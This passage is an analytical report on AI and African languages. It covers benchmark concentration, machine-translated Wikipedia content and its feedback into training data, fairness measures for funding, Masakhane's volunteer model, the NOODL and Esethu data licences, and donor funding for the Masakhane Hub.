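Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, predict that AI is more likely to speed up language loss than to slow it. They expect schools, businesses and governments to depend on AI, which would make online support increasingly important to a language's survival. In *African Business*, Jan Buys, one of MzansiLM's developers, calls the cycle in which large languages gain more data and better tools a "compounding inequality". Garner (2025), in *Leapfrogging literacy?*, worries that people who let a language model write for them hand over some of their thinking to a system trained mainly on Western writing. This could happen even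 if the model's Gikuyu grammar were perfect.

Khanna and Li's evidence is a comparison of 7,613 languages. They scored each language's presence online and its strength offline, which they based on its number of native speakers and whether children still learn it. About 27% were "Invisible Giants", strong offline but nearly absent online. The name is misleading because Khanna and Li say these roughly 2,000 languages have millions of speakers, but only about 400 languages have at least one million, so most of the "giants" must have fewer. The comparison also covers a single period, so it can't show that any language lost speakers because it was missing from the web. If anything, it shows that a language can stay strong offline with almost no digital support, at least so far.

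There is little evidence for the hopeful prediction either. Khanna and Li cite a 2013 study by Kornai, who found that languages with digital records but no everyday speakers rarely gained a larger presence online, however much material researchers added. Kornai also introduced the term "digital language death" for a language's absence from online life, though people may still speak the language at home every day. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) applies the term to about 95% of the world's languages.

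### Roads, schools and larger neighbours

Languages were losing speakers long before chatbots existed. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Language Preservation* (2025) cites earlier research that linked endangerment to denser road networks and more years of schooling, but found that contact with other languages was not a main cause in itself. That research also projected that language loss could triple within 40 years without intervention. Even a steep decline in an African language's speakers would therefore not be enough, on its own, to show that AI was responsible.

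Small African languages often lose speakers to a larger African language, such as Swahili in Tanzania or Wolof in Senegal. A good Swahili chatbot could therefore help Swahili compete with English while giving Tanzanians another reason to stop using Sukuma or Zaramo.

To find the effect of technology, researchers would have to measure how often people switch languages only because their tools work better in another one. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026) proposes this for Hakka, a Chinese language. In Uganda, a team could give some bilingual people a voice assistant that works well in both Luganda and English, give others one that works well only in English, and compare which language each group uses after six months.

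### Why researchers keep choosing Swahili

Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the Landscape of African NLP*, analysed 734 research papers on African language technology from 2019 to 2024. The papers covered 2,271 languages and dialects, but more than 70% of these appeared in fewer than five papers. The search terms included the names of 53 languages in NLLB-200, so the search was more likely to find work on those languages. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) makes the same criticism.

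Test sets are even more concentrated on a few languages. Swahili is the only African language in XNLI, a widely used test of inference, and in TyDi QA, a set of questions and answers, according to *Natural language processing for African languages*. The only African languages in MASSIVE, which tests whether assistants understand commands, are Afrikaans, Amharic and Swahili. To compare a new model with earlier ones, researchers need a test that others have used, so each new Swahili result makes Swahili a more convenient choice for the next paper.

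For each language, the table shows how many of ten models cover it, as counted by Hussen and colleagues, and how much text it has in the web collection mC4, as listed in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

| Language | Models covering it, out of ten | Tokens in mC4 |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 8 | 1 billion |
| Hausa | 7 | 200 million |
| Igbo | 6 | 90 million |
| Luganda | 5 | 0 |
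| Nigerian Pidgin | 4 | 0 |

Amharic appears in all ten models, but two of them were designed for Ethiopian languages. Zulu appears in only four, although it has a reputation as a favoured language.

The number of speakers explains part of the pattern. Eleven of the 20 most studied languages in Alabi and colleagues' survey are also among Africa's most spoken. Afrikaans, Tswana, Northern Sotho and Tsonga are in the top 20 despite having far fewer speakers, probably because South Africa has more universities and research money than most of the continent. African Business lists Northern Sotho, also called Sepedi, as largely overlooked even in African-language AI, but its place in the top 20 contradicts this. The magazine's other example, Southern Ndebele, is better. It got its own Wikipedia only after October 2024, and that edition had 203 articles in August 2025.

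Funding is harder to count because one grant often covers several languages. The African Next Voices money, for instance, paid for recordings in Kikuyu and Luo as well as Hausa and Yoruba.

The gap between the few dozen languages with test sets and the many hundreds without has probably widened, because systems for the first group have improved while many languages in the second still have no tools. *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), from the South African research group Data Science for Social Impact, reports that Common Crawl, the open web archive most developers start from, recognises only 28 African languages. Developers who select pages by those language labels will miss the text in other African languages.

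Concentrating money on a few languages can also help smaller ones. Gritta and colleagues' translation model improved in Northern Sotho after training on close relatives such as Tswana. Money spent on Tswana may therefore help Northern Sotho more than the same money divided among ten unrelated languages. This approach would do little for a language with no well-supported relative.

### Machine translation on small Wikipedias

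Wikipedia's Content Translation tool shows editors an existing article beside a machine translation, which they are supposed to correct before publishing. Since 2023, Wikipedia has also had its own translation service, MinT, which uses NLLB-200 and other open models. MinT supports more than 70 languages that the site's other translation services don't, including 27 that have no Wikipedia yet, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*.

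Software created huge numbers of articles in the Egyptian Arabic edition of Wikipedia by translating English templates, without any correction. A template is a fixed sentence, such as "X is a village in Y", that a program fills in from a list. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) describes this practice and argues that the resulting articles represent neither Egyptians' culture nor their dialect.

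African-language Wikipedias have often added articles while scoring low on depth, a rough measure based mainly on the number of edits and supporting pages per article. The Hausa and Igbo editions grew by about 30% between October 2024 and August 2025, but their depth scores were 1 and 0, compared with 38 for Afrikaans. *African Language Wikipedias*, a blog post that tracks these figures, reports that both editions commonly contain short articles without sources and articles copied from another language with English names left in.

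It is unclear how much of the text on African-language Wikipedias is machine translation. Volunteers on four of these editions told MIT Technology Review that uncorrected machine translations made up 40% to 60% of their articles. For Swahili, two sources seem to disagree. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 106 Swahili articles and flagged 44 (41.5%) as made with the translation tool or by bots, the highest rate of any language it examined. But in Wikimedia's *Deletion statistics comparison*, only 21 of about 2,600 new Swahili articles from April to June 2024 came from the tool.

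Both can be right. The 106 articles were on subjects that many editions cover, and editors are more likely to translate such articles than one about a Tanzanian village. The check also flagged articles whose recent editors were mostly bots, though a bot may only have repaired links in text that a person wrote. Wikimedia's count leaves out bots. Neither method detects Google translations that an editor pastes in by hand.

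Editors have sometimes responded by deleting articles. In those three months of 2024, Swahili editors deleted six of the 21 articles made with the tool (29%) and under 2% of other articles. In early 2023, the two rates were almost the same, at about 13%. Across all Wikipedias, editors deleted 4.7% of translated articles and 11.5% of other articles. The translations may have been better, or nobody may have checked them. The Shona edition, for example, had two active editors and more than 11,000 articles in 2025.

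Larger Wikipedia communities have more people to enforce rules. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that in 2026 editors restricted several paid contributors whose AI translations had swapped sources or added unsupported sentences. Kenneth Wehr, who had deleted almost everything in the Greenlandic edition, eventually asked Wikimedia to close it, and Wikimedia agreed.

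Human editing doesn't always improve a machine translation. For *Evaluating Native-Speaker Preferences on Machine Translation and Post-Edits for Five African Languages*, El Oirghi, Gwadabe and Carpuat (2026) showed native speakers machine translations from Wikipedia beside the versions editors had published, without saying which was which. The speakers preferred the raw machine translation 86% of the time in Zulu and 62% in Igbo, but only 27% in Yoruba and about 4% in Hausa. In Zulu and Igbo, they often complained that editors had left out information.

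These percentages don't mean that raw machine translation into Zulu is usually good, because the team included only pairs in which both versions had scored reasonably well on an automatic metric and the editor had changed between 5 and 40 characters. This excluded the worst translations and those that editors had completely rewritten. Some editors may also have shortened the text on purpose. Even so, a developer who assumes human-edited articles are clean training data would often be wrong.

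### When translations become training data

Machine translation errors can feed back into later systems and make them worse. For example, NLLB-200 might mistranslate a word in an English article into Hausa. If an editor publishes the translation, a crawler could collect the page, and a developer could train a new model on it as if a Hausa speaker had written it. The new model could then learn the wrong word and repeat it in more translations. The risk is greater for languages with little training text, where there may be few correct examples to outnumber the mistake.

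*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how much of the web is machine-translated. The study grouped 6.4 billion web sentences in 90 languages into sets with the same meaning. Few people would pay translators to put an article about six tips for boat owners into eight languages, so a sentence that exists in many languages was probably machine-translated. The average translated sentence belonged to a set covering 8.6 languages in the ten languages with the least text, compared with four in the ten with the most.

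Sentences that were available in eight or more languages had worse translations than those in only two, scoring 68.3 compared with 74.5 on an automatic quality measure. Much of the more widely translated text appeared to be low-quality English articles that websites had translated to earn advertising money.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large share of all web text in lower-resource languages. They couldn't calculate the share for the 36 smallest of their 90 languages because they had no count of the total text in those languages. They measured translation quality only among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. The web pages they studied date from 2017 to 2020, before chatbots made text even easier to produce. The finding does not extend to languages that no system could translate.

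This test would also make a Bible verse in Hausa look machine-made, because people have translated the Bible and Jehovah's Witnesses' magazines into hundreds of languages. Only about 5% of the English sentences in the largest sets were religious, but the share could be much higher in an African language whose web text is mostly scripture. A filter that removed every sentence with many translations might discard some of the best human writing available in that language.

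Simpler filters can remove a lot of automatic text. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) found that removing near-duplicate articles cut the most from editions with the most bot-written content, because template articles differ in only a few words. The same filter would miss an ordinary machine translation because it resembles no other article in its language.

Machine-made text can help a model. Gritta and colleagues got their best results from synthetic translations, but they knew which text was synthetic and filtered it. Crawled text has no such label. The loop is plausible and every step in it happens, but nobody has measured how much worse it has made translation into any African language.

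### Dialects, spelling and tone marks

Technology may also reduce variety within a language. Printing favoured some dialects, as the mission Bibles did. *Losing our Tail, Again* argues that language models differ from earlier technology because they write text themselves instead of only storing or correcting it.

Language models could reduce variety in a language by favouring common words. Suppose that 70% of Igbo writers use one word for something and 30% use another. A model that always picks the most probable word would use the first every time. Many models choose partly at random, but often with a setting that makes likely words even likelier. If the setting squares the two probabilities and rescales them, 70% becomes 84%. If the next model were trained only on that output and used the same setting, the figure would rise to 97%. Real training data still includes plenty of human writing,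 so the change would be slower, and speakers might not adopt the model's word choices anyway.

A common standard has benefits too. Khanna and Li point out that a model can't support science in Zulu if its training text has no Zulu words for dinosaurs or evolution. A tool that spread one agreed set of terms could help schools teach science in Zulu, even if some speakers would have chosen different words.

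Current systems handle linguistic variety badly. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) found that even in Swahili, the best-supported case, models perform poorly on dialects, mixed languages and urban youth slang. Only 5.5% of the papers that Alabi and colleagues surveyed dealt with mixed-language text or speech, although many Africans mix languages every day.

Standard Fongbe spelling, like Yoruba's, requires tone marks, but many people type without them, so developers can choose which spelling their tools support. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026) notes that some datasets keep the marks and others remove them, which makes the datasets hard to combine. A keyboard that restored the marks automatically would help people write standard Fongbe, but a search engine that recognised only marked words would not work for people who leave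 them out.

### Languages that people speak more than they write

For many languages, speech systems may matter more than text tools. The Fongbe speakers who judged translations for Adjovi and colleagues rated their own reading and writing low, but their speaking at 4.57 out of 5 and their listening at 4.71. Hausa speakers gave their speaking a similar rating, 4.50, but rated their reading (4.0) and writing (3.5) higher than the Fongbe speakers did, which the researchers attribute to the teaching of written Hausa in Nigeria and Niger.

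The team recruited only seven Fongbe speakers and six Hausa speakers, but it found them through universities, so most Fongbe speakers probably read the language less well than these participants do. Even if a chatbot wrote perfect Fongbe, most speakers would still find it hard to read. A chatbot that understood and spoke Fongbe could give the language new uses before schools teach it.

Such a system would also have to follow people who change languages mid-sentence. Gibson (2026) reports in *Intron brings natural African language mixing to voice AI* that when the health organisation Audere tested its Self-Cav chatbot with South African speakers, switching into Zulu caused more transcription errors than anything else. Intron has since released speech recognition for mixed speech in 12 African languages. The article is based on Intron's announcement, so the company's claims to outperform Google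 and others need independent tests.

If a speech recogniser fails whenever someone mixes Zulu and English, users will find it easiest to speak only English. A better recogniser would remove that pressure, but it could still work better for one form of Zulu than for others if nearly all its training recordings came from Durban or Johannesburg.

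## What would a fair distribution be, and who should control the data?

Nobody has the money or the trained staff to improve translation for all of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages at once, so developers and funders have to choose which goal to pursue, and each goal would direct the same budget to different people. They could aim for equal quality in every language, favour the languages with the most speakers, start with the worst served, or guarantee a minimum level of quality in essential services.

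### Counting people or counting languages

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a measure of how well a technology serves the world's languages. It starts with utility, u, which is the technology's performance in a language divided by the best possible performance. For translation they took a BLEU score of 70 as the best possible, because it was the highest score in their data, so a score of 35 gives a utility of 0.5. Each language, l, also gets a weight, d, based on its number of speakers, n:

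d_l = n_l^τ / Σₖ n_k^τ

The overall measure, M, adds up weight times utility for all languages:

M = Σ_l d_l × u_l

Whoever uses the measure chooses the exponent τ (tau). A language counts in proportion to its number of speakers at τ = 1, and every language counts the same at τ = 0. M is 1 if the technology is perfect in every language and 0 if it is useless in all of them.

Suppose three languages have 100 million, 10 million and 1 million speakers, and translation into them has utilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The two extremes give very different results:

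M (τ = 1) = (100 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1) / 111 = 0.86

M (τ = 0) = (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.50

At τ = 0.5, M is 0.75. The translations are the same in all three cases.

The choice of τ also changes which language should receive funding next. Improving a well-served language usually costs more, because developers have already made the easy improvements. Suppose one grant could raise utility by 0.01 in the largest language, 0.08 in the middle one or 0.20 in the smallest. The table shows how much each option would add to M.

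| τ | 100 million speakers | 10 million speakers | 1 million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0090 | 0.0072 | 0.0018 |
| 0.5 | 0.0071 | 0.0179 | 0.0141 |
| 0 | 0.0033 | 0.0267 | 0.0667 |

A funder who gives every speaker equal weight would spend the grant on the largest language, although it already has the best translations. A funder who gives every language equal weight would choose the smallest, and one who compromises between the two approaches would choose the middle one.

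Blasi and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. When they counted people, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish came near the top of the list. Intermediate values favoured languages that are both large and badly served, including Amharic, Bambara, Oromo and Yoruba. Lower values favoured very small languages such as Warlpiri in Australia.

Researchers followed neither principle. The economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of papers about it better than the number of speakers did. Papers that covered more languages did not get more citations, so researchers had little career incentive to look beyond English.

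### What each standard leaves out

The case for counting people is that everyone's needs matter equally, whatever language they speak. Counting people also makes a large part of the problem manageable, because a few languages cover most of the population. Gwadabe and Taban, in *From Data to Impact*, count nearly one billion speakers of about 50 major languages, on a continent of 1.5 billion people. If those 50 languages had perfect tools and the others had none, M for Africa would be about 0.67 when weighted by speakers (τ = 1) and 0.025 when every language counts equally (τ = 0).

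The main objection is that speakers of small languages could wait forever, because Swahili translation can always be improved. The number of speakers is also a poor measure of need, because it counts an Afrikaans speaker who works in English every day as much as a Fulani herder who speaks only Fulfulde. Counting only people who have no well-served second language would be better, but good data on second languages is scarce.

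Counting every language equally (τ = 0) protects small languages, but the result depends on which varieties linguists classify as languages and which as dialects. If they split Fulani into five languages, it would get five times the weight with the same number of speakers. Some small languages also already have good tools. Icelandic has fewer than 400,000 speakers and far better tools than Hausa, yet an improvement in Icelandic would count as much as an equal improvement in Hausa.

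Equal quality is a stricter goal than equal weight. Chair, who leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, argues that AI must meet comparable standards across languages. That is reasonable to ask of a clinic that offers one chatbot to all its patients, but as a rule for the whole field it is flawed, because developers could meet it by making English worse without helping anyone in Africa. GPT-4.1's smaller gap, for example, came mostly from a lower English score.

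Equal spending would not produce equal quality either. With the same amount of audio, a speech recogniser made more errors in Zulu than in Kinyarwanda. Equal data would cost less than it might seem. At the $240 an hour that the African Next Voices recordings appear to have cost, 500 hours in each of 2,000 languages would cost $240 million. But many of those languages have too few speakers, or too little agreement on spelling, to produce 500 hours of transcribed speech at that price.

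No value of τ gives priority to the worst served, because raising a language's u from 0.9 to 1.0 adds as much to M as raising it from 0.1 to 0.2. One way to add that priority is to replace u with its square root, which rises fastest near zero. In the example above, a funder who counts people would then prefer the middle language to the largest, with a gain of 0.0049 against 0.0047.

Under a stricter rule, all the money would go to whichever language is worst served. Hundreds of African languages have no tools at all, so the rule gives no way to choose among them. Following it could also use up the whole budget on one very difficult language while millions of Hausa speakers waited for an inexpensive improvement.

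A minimum level of quality applies to a service rather than a budget. A health ministry might allow a chatbot in a language only if speakers find at least 98% of its answers correct and understandable, and pay for interpreters in the other languages. Under a sensible minimum, staff in the Belgian asylum centres could probably have sent the Somali messages but not the Tigrinya ones.

This minimum standard fits what is known about harm better than M does. A leaflet with half its doses wrong is not half as useful as a correct one, and Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that real usefulness may not rise in a straight line with test scores. But progress below the minimum doesn't count, and a provider can meet the standard by dropping a language. The standard therefore has to come with a duty to offer an alternative, such as a human interpreter.

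A minimum level is the easiest of the four to justify for hospitals and asylum offices, because a bad translation there can be worse than none. It does little to help a funder decide which recordings to pay for. For that decision, an intermediate τ is easier to defend than either extreme, because it directs money to languages such as Oromo that have many speakers and poor tools. It does not help a language with 5,000 speakers, which would need a separate budget for preservation.

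### What Masakhane's volunteers built

All four standards treat speakers as recipients of technology, whereas Masakhane's founders wanted speakers to build it. Nekoto and colleagues describe translation research as a series of jobs: writing texts, translating them, selecting data, training systems and judging the output. In most earlier work on African languages, the people who did the last three jobs could not speak the language.

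Masakhane set no entry requirements and gave nobody a fixed role. Someone who wanted to translate school materials could follow a tutorial, train a small system on Google's free computers and find a mentor to help improve it. Volunteers met by video every week, voted on the agenda and shared notes with those who missed the meeting. Foreign researchers could join too, and often taught technical skills while learning about the languages.

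Within a year the community had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. They published 45 baseline systems, most of them translating from English, for more than 30 African languages. Some members also created new data. Nigerian members translated their own stories and university theses into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian held sessions with Damara speakers to record phrases about clothing, songs and prayers. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped the group obtain parliamentary translations that were officially public but hard to access.

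Having speakers in the group also made human checks quick. Eleven volunteers corrected 707 machine translations in nine languages in ten days. The Igbo system had scored 35 BLEU on religious test sentences, but its translation of a COVID-19 questionnaire scored only 12 against the volunteers' corrected version. Yoruba had about as much training text and scored 86 on the questionnaire. Nekoto and colleagues attribute the difference to Igbo's many dialects, which were mixed in the training data. The strictness of individual volunteers may also have affected the scores, since only the Hausa translations had two evaluators.

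The project shows that a large volunteer community can do this work, but without a comparison group, it can't show that participation produced better systems than a paid team would have. Most of the systems depended on JW300, which Masakhane later had to stop using because of copyright. Working online also excluded many of the people whose languages the community wanted to serve, and unpaid work is easiest for people who already have a salary.

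Speakers who took part in the research had no control over how the results were used, because anyone could download them. Some members would not accept this. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Namibian project collected more than 5,000 Oshindonga sentences with English translations but did not release them, because no existing licence would have ensured that the people who made the data benefited.

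### Two licences that charge some users

The usual open licences set the same terms for every user. Under CC0, the owner gives up all rights to a dataset, while CC BY requires only that users give credit. Under two newer licences, only some users have to pay.

Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino led the drafting of the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which they launched in Dakar in September 2024. Omino had earlier been involved in the JW300 case. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* summarises its terms:

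- **Users in developing countries** may use, change and share the data without paying. They must credit the creators, put any adapted version under the same or a compatible licence, and check where a recipient is before sending data outside the developing world.
- **Users elsewhere** must pay a royalty or provide another benefit before they use the data. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, give access to computers and joint research as examples.
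- **The dataset's provider** decides what the benefit is and receives it.
- **Anyone who breaks the terms** loses the right to use the data but regains it by correcting the breach within 30 days.

Under the NOODL licence, a developing country is any country that the World Bank does not class as high-income, according to *NOODL. An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026), a review commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation. In April 2026 that included China, so a Chinese AI company could use the data free, while a small Portuguese university had to offer something in return. If the World Bank reclassified China as high-income, Chinese companies would have five years to comply with the terms for high-income countries.

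The licence's rule on commercial use is unclear. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell products made from the data only outside the developing world, so that speakers never have to pay for something built from their own recordings. On this reading, a company in Nairobi could sell a Luo voice assistant in London but not in Kisumu, where most of its customers would be. But Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the licence's text. A startup would need a lawyer to tell it which account is right, even though the main attraction of a standard licence is its simple terms.

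NOODL also gives little guidance on how the provider should share what it receives. A separate companion form, the Split Sheet, lets contributors record who did what and agree on percentages in advance. Communities are supposed to help choose the benefit, but Tarkowski notes that the licence does not require this. A university could therefore collect the payment for recordings made by hundreds of farmers.

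The Esethu licence, from the South African company Lelapa AI and its partners, builds on NOODL but sets different terms. Anyone in the world may use the data for research and other noncommercial purposes, with credit and under the same licence. Companies need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, though Lelapa and its partners waive the fee for African companies. A company counts as African if it is registered and based in an African country, or if it operates abroad but Africans are its largest shareholders. All proceeds must go towards new datasets in Xhosa or another African language.

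| | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the data free | Users in developing countries | Researchers anywhere; African companies |
| Who pays | Users in high-income countries | Non-African companies |
| What they pay | Money or another agreed benefit | A fee |
| Who receives it | The dataset's provider | A data partner, to pay for new datasets |

Under Esethu, speakers are paid for recording work but don't receive a share of the licence fees. The first dataset contains ten hours of Xhosa speech from eight paid speakers. Rajab and colleagues project that licence income could expand it to 893 hours within a year, but their stated assumptions don't support that. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of the cost of the original dataset and rises by 20% each quarter. Over 12 months this adds up to 16% of the original cost, enough for about an hour and a half of new speech. Reaching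 893 hours would require far more customers, or far cheaper recordings, than the paper describes, and the paper reports no actual sales.

### Protection from extraction, or another barrier?

Okorie and Omino explain the need for such licences with a story. Four African researchers and their colleagues build a dataset in 20 languages, and their funder releases it under CC0. A global technology company uses the dataset to make a translation tool, then charges more for it than the schools and startups that contributed can afford. The characters are invented, but Okorie and Omino say they drew on years of conversations with African data scientists.

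A student in Kenya and a multinational company have the same right to download an open dataset, but only the company has the computers and staff to turn it into a product quickly. Okorie and Omino compare this inequality with a 2022 ruling by South Africa's Constitutional Court, which held that copyright law could not treat blind readers as if they had the same access to books as everyone else. Tarkowski adds that a large company's product may take over the market before local developers have raised the money to start.

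Creative Commons, the organisation behind CC0 and CC BY, also reports hearing in its discussions that these licences sometimes help global companies benefit from African language data while the communities that made the data do not. Omino says "the way open is existing right now is actually harming" these communities.

The story is weaker evidence than it seems. When the company copies the dataset, the researchers still have it, and a competitor could use it to build a cheaper tool. The harm comes from the product's price. If the company had added the 20 languages to a free chatbot, millions of speakers might have gained more from that than from any licence fee.

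Restrictions can also leave a language out of large models. A developer that trains one model on hundreds of languages has little reason to negotiate over ten hours of speech in a language with few paying customers. Bargaining power is therefore greatest for languages that companies want, such as Swahili and Hausa, and smallest for those that most need support. Restrictions also make datasets harder to combine. NOODL and Esethu each require adapted versions of a dataset to carry the original licence's terms, so a team probably could not publish a speech collection that combined Luo data under one licence with Xhosa data under the other.

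These licences partly conflict with what many of the same researchers want from copyright law. The *Masakhane* case study argues that African countries should adopt exceptions for text mining, which might have protected the community's use of JW300. But a broad exception could also let a foreign company train on a NOODL dataset without paying. Researchers can resolve this by asking for freedom to do research and payment for commercial use, as Esethu does. NOODL's terms depend mostly on the user's country, so a linguist in Lisbon owes something even for non-commercial work.

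Enforcement is a problem for both. Okorie and Omino concede that once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to find out who has used it, let alone sue them. They suggest that governments set rules for how AI developers use other people's data. A provider could also release files only to people who sign an agreement, as some data platforms already allow, but someone has to run the system and answer requests.

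These arguments are still mostly about what might happen. Tarkowski found only one dataset licensed under NOODL in April 2026, a collection of Luo speech from Maseno University in Kenya. Its contributors chose the licence themselves after workshops on the alternatives, which gave them more say than most people get over their recordings. It is unknown whether anyone abroad will pay to use the collection. Until some of these datasets earn money, free research use with a charge for large companies looks like the safer design, because it would hinder research little if the income never arrives.

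### What governments have promised

The African Union endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It encourages governments to write national strategies and to support African datasets, including datasets in African languages. The strategy does not bind member states and has no dedicated budget for languages.

National policies are still uncommon outside the 12 countries that Azime and colleagues counted. Nigeria has produced something more concrete, an open language model called N-ATLAS, which its communications ministry backed and first released in September 2025. The model covers Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English, but not yet Nigeria's roughly 500 other languages, so it follows the principle of serving the most speakers first.

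Governments could also publish the translations they already have, which would be much cheaper. South African taxpayers had already paid for the parliamentary texts that Masakhane's volunteer helped to make available. The Xhosa recordings under the Esethu licence are readings from *Vuk'uzenzele*, a South African government magazine published in several languages. Unlike scripture, this kind of text covers health, jobs and public services.

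### The Masakhane Hub and its funders

Most of the identifiable money for African-language AI comes from foreign donors and technology companies, and much of it now goes through the Masakhane African Languages Hub. Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* reported the $10 million commitment while Masakhane was still in talks to become the centre for this work. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) lists a grant of $4,998,785 over 40 months to the Hub's parent organisation. Google's *Supporting the future of AI Research in Africa and globally* announces $3 million from Google.org, the company's charitable arm. Some of these grants may be part of the $10 million, so adding the three figures could count the same money twice.

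Britain and Canada also support the Hub through a much larger programme, AI for Development. The FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry, puts the programme's second phase at £63.6 million over five years, of which Britain pays £53 million. Only part of that money is for languages, because it also covers AI policy, training and innovation across Africa and Asia.

The Hub aims to reach one billion Africans by 2029. Its more concrete targets are 500 hours of speech in each of 50 languages and test sets for up to 100. In January 2026 it invited proposals for datasets in those 50 languages, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026). At $240 an hour, the speech target alone would cost $6 million, which the sums above could cover. Reaching a billion people would also require someone to turn the recordings into useful services that people can afford.

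A second call, LINGUA Africa, offered each project up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits, iAfrica reported. The Hub received more than 800 applications from 64 countries and chose 26 winners, or about one in 30, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). The total in cash can't exceed $6.5 million and is probably lower, because Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement Successful Applicants* says some winners receive only computing credits.

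The list of winners in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* suggests a compromise between allocating money by number of speakers and spreading it across languages. Swahili, Luo and Chichewa each appear in five projects, but the call also funds work on Tanzanian Sign Language, schoolbooks and speech in Awngi, an Ethiopian language, and Tjwao, which only a handful of people in Zimbabwe still speak fluently. Twenty-one of the 26 lead organisations are based in Africa. Microsoft says the languages have more than 500 million speakers, though not all of them will necessarily benefit. The winners were chosen only in August 2026, so they have had little time to produce anything that outsiders could test.

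Funders also influence who controls the results. Tarkowski reports that they typically require grant recipients to release data under CC0, but Okorie has argued that they should let recipients choose the licence. LINGUA Africa's stated aim is to create open language resources. Its four partners include Microsoft and Google.org, and both Microsoft and Google sell AI products. If grant recipients use ordinary open licences, both companies could train on the data for free. Speakers may get better products as a result, and the grants pay for work that might otherwise not happen. Under NOODL, the companies would first have to negotiate with each dataset's provider. Chair says the Hub is preparing its own guidance on licensing and credit, which could give applicants more choice if its funders accept it.
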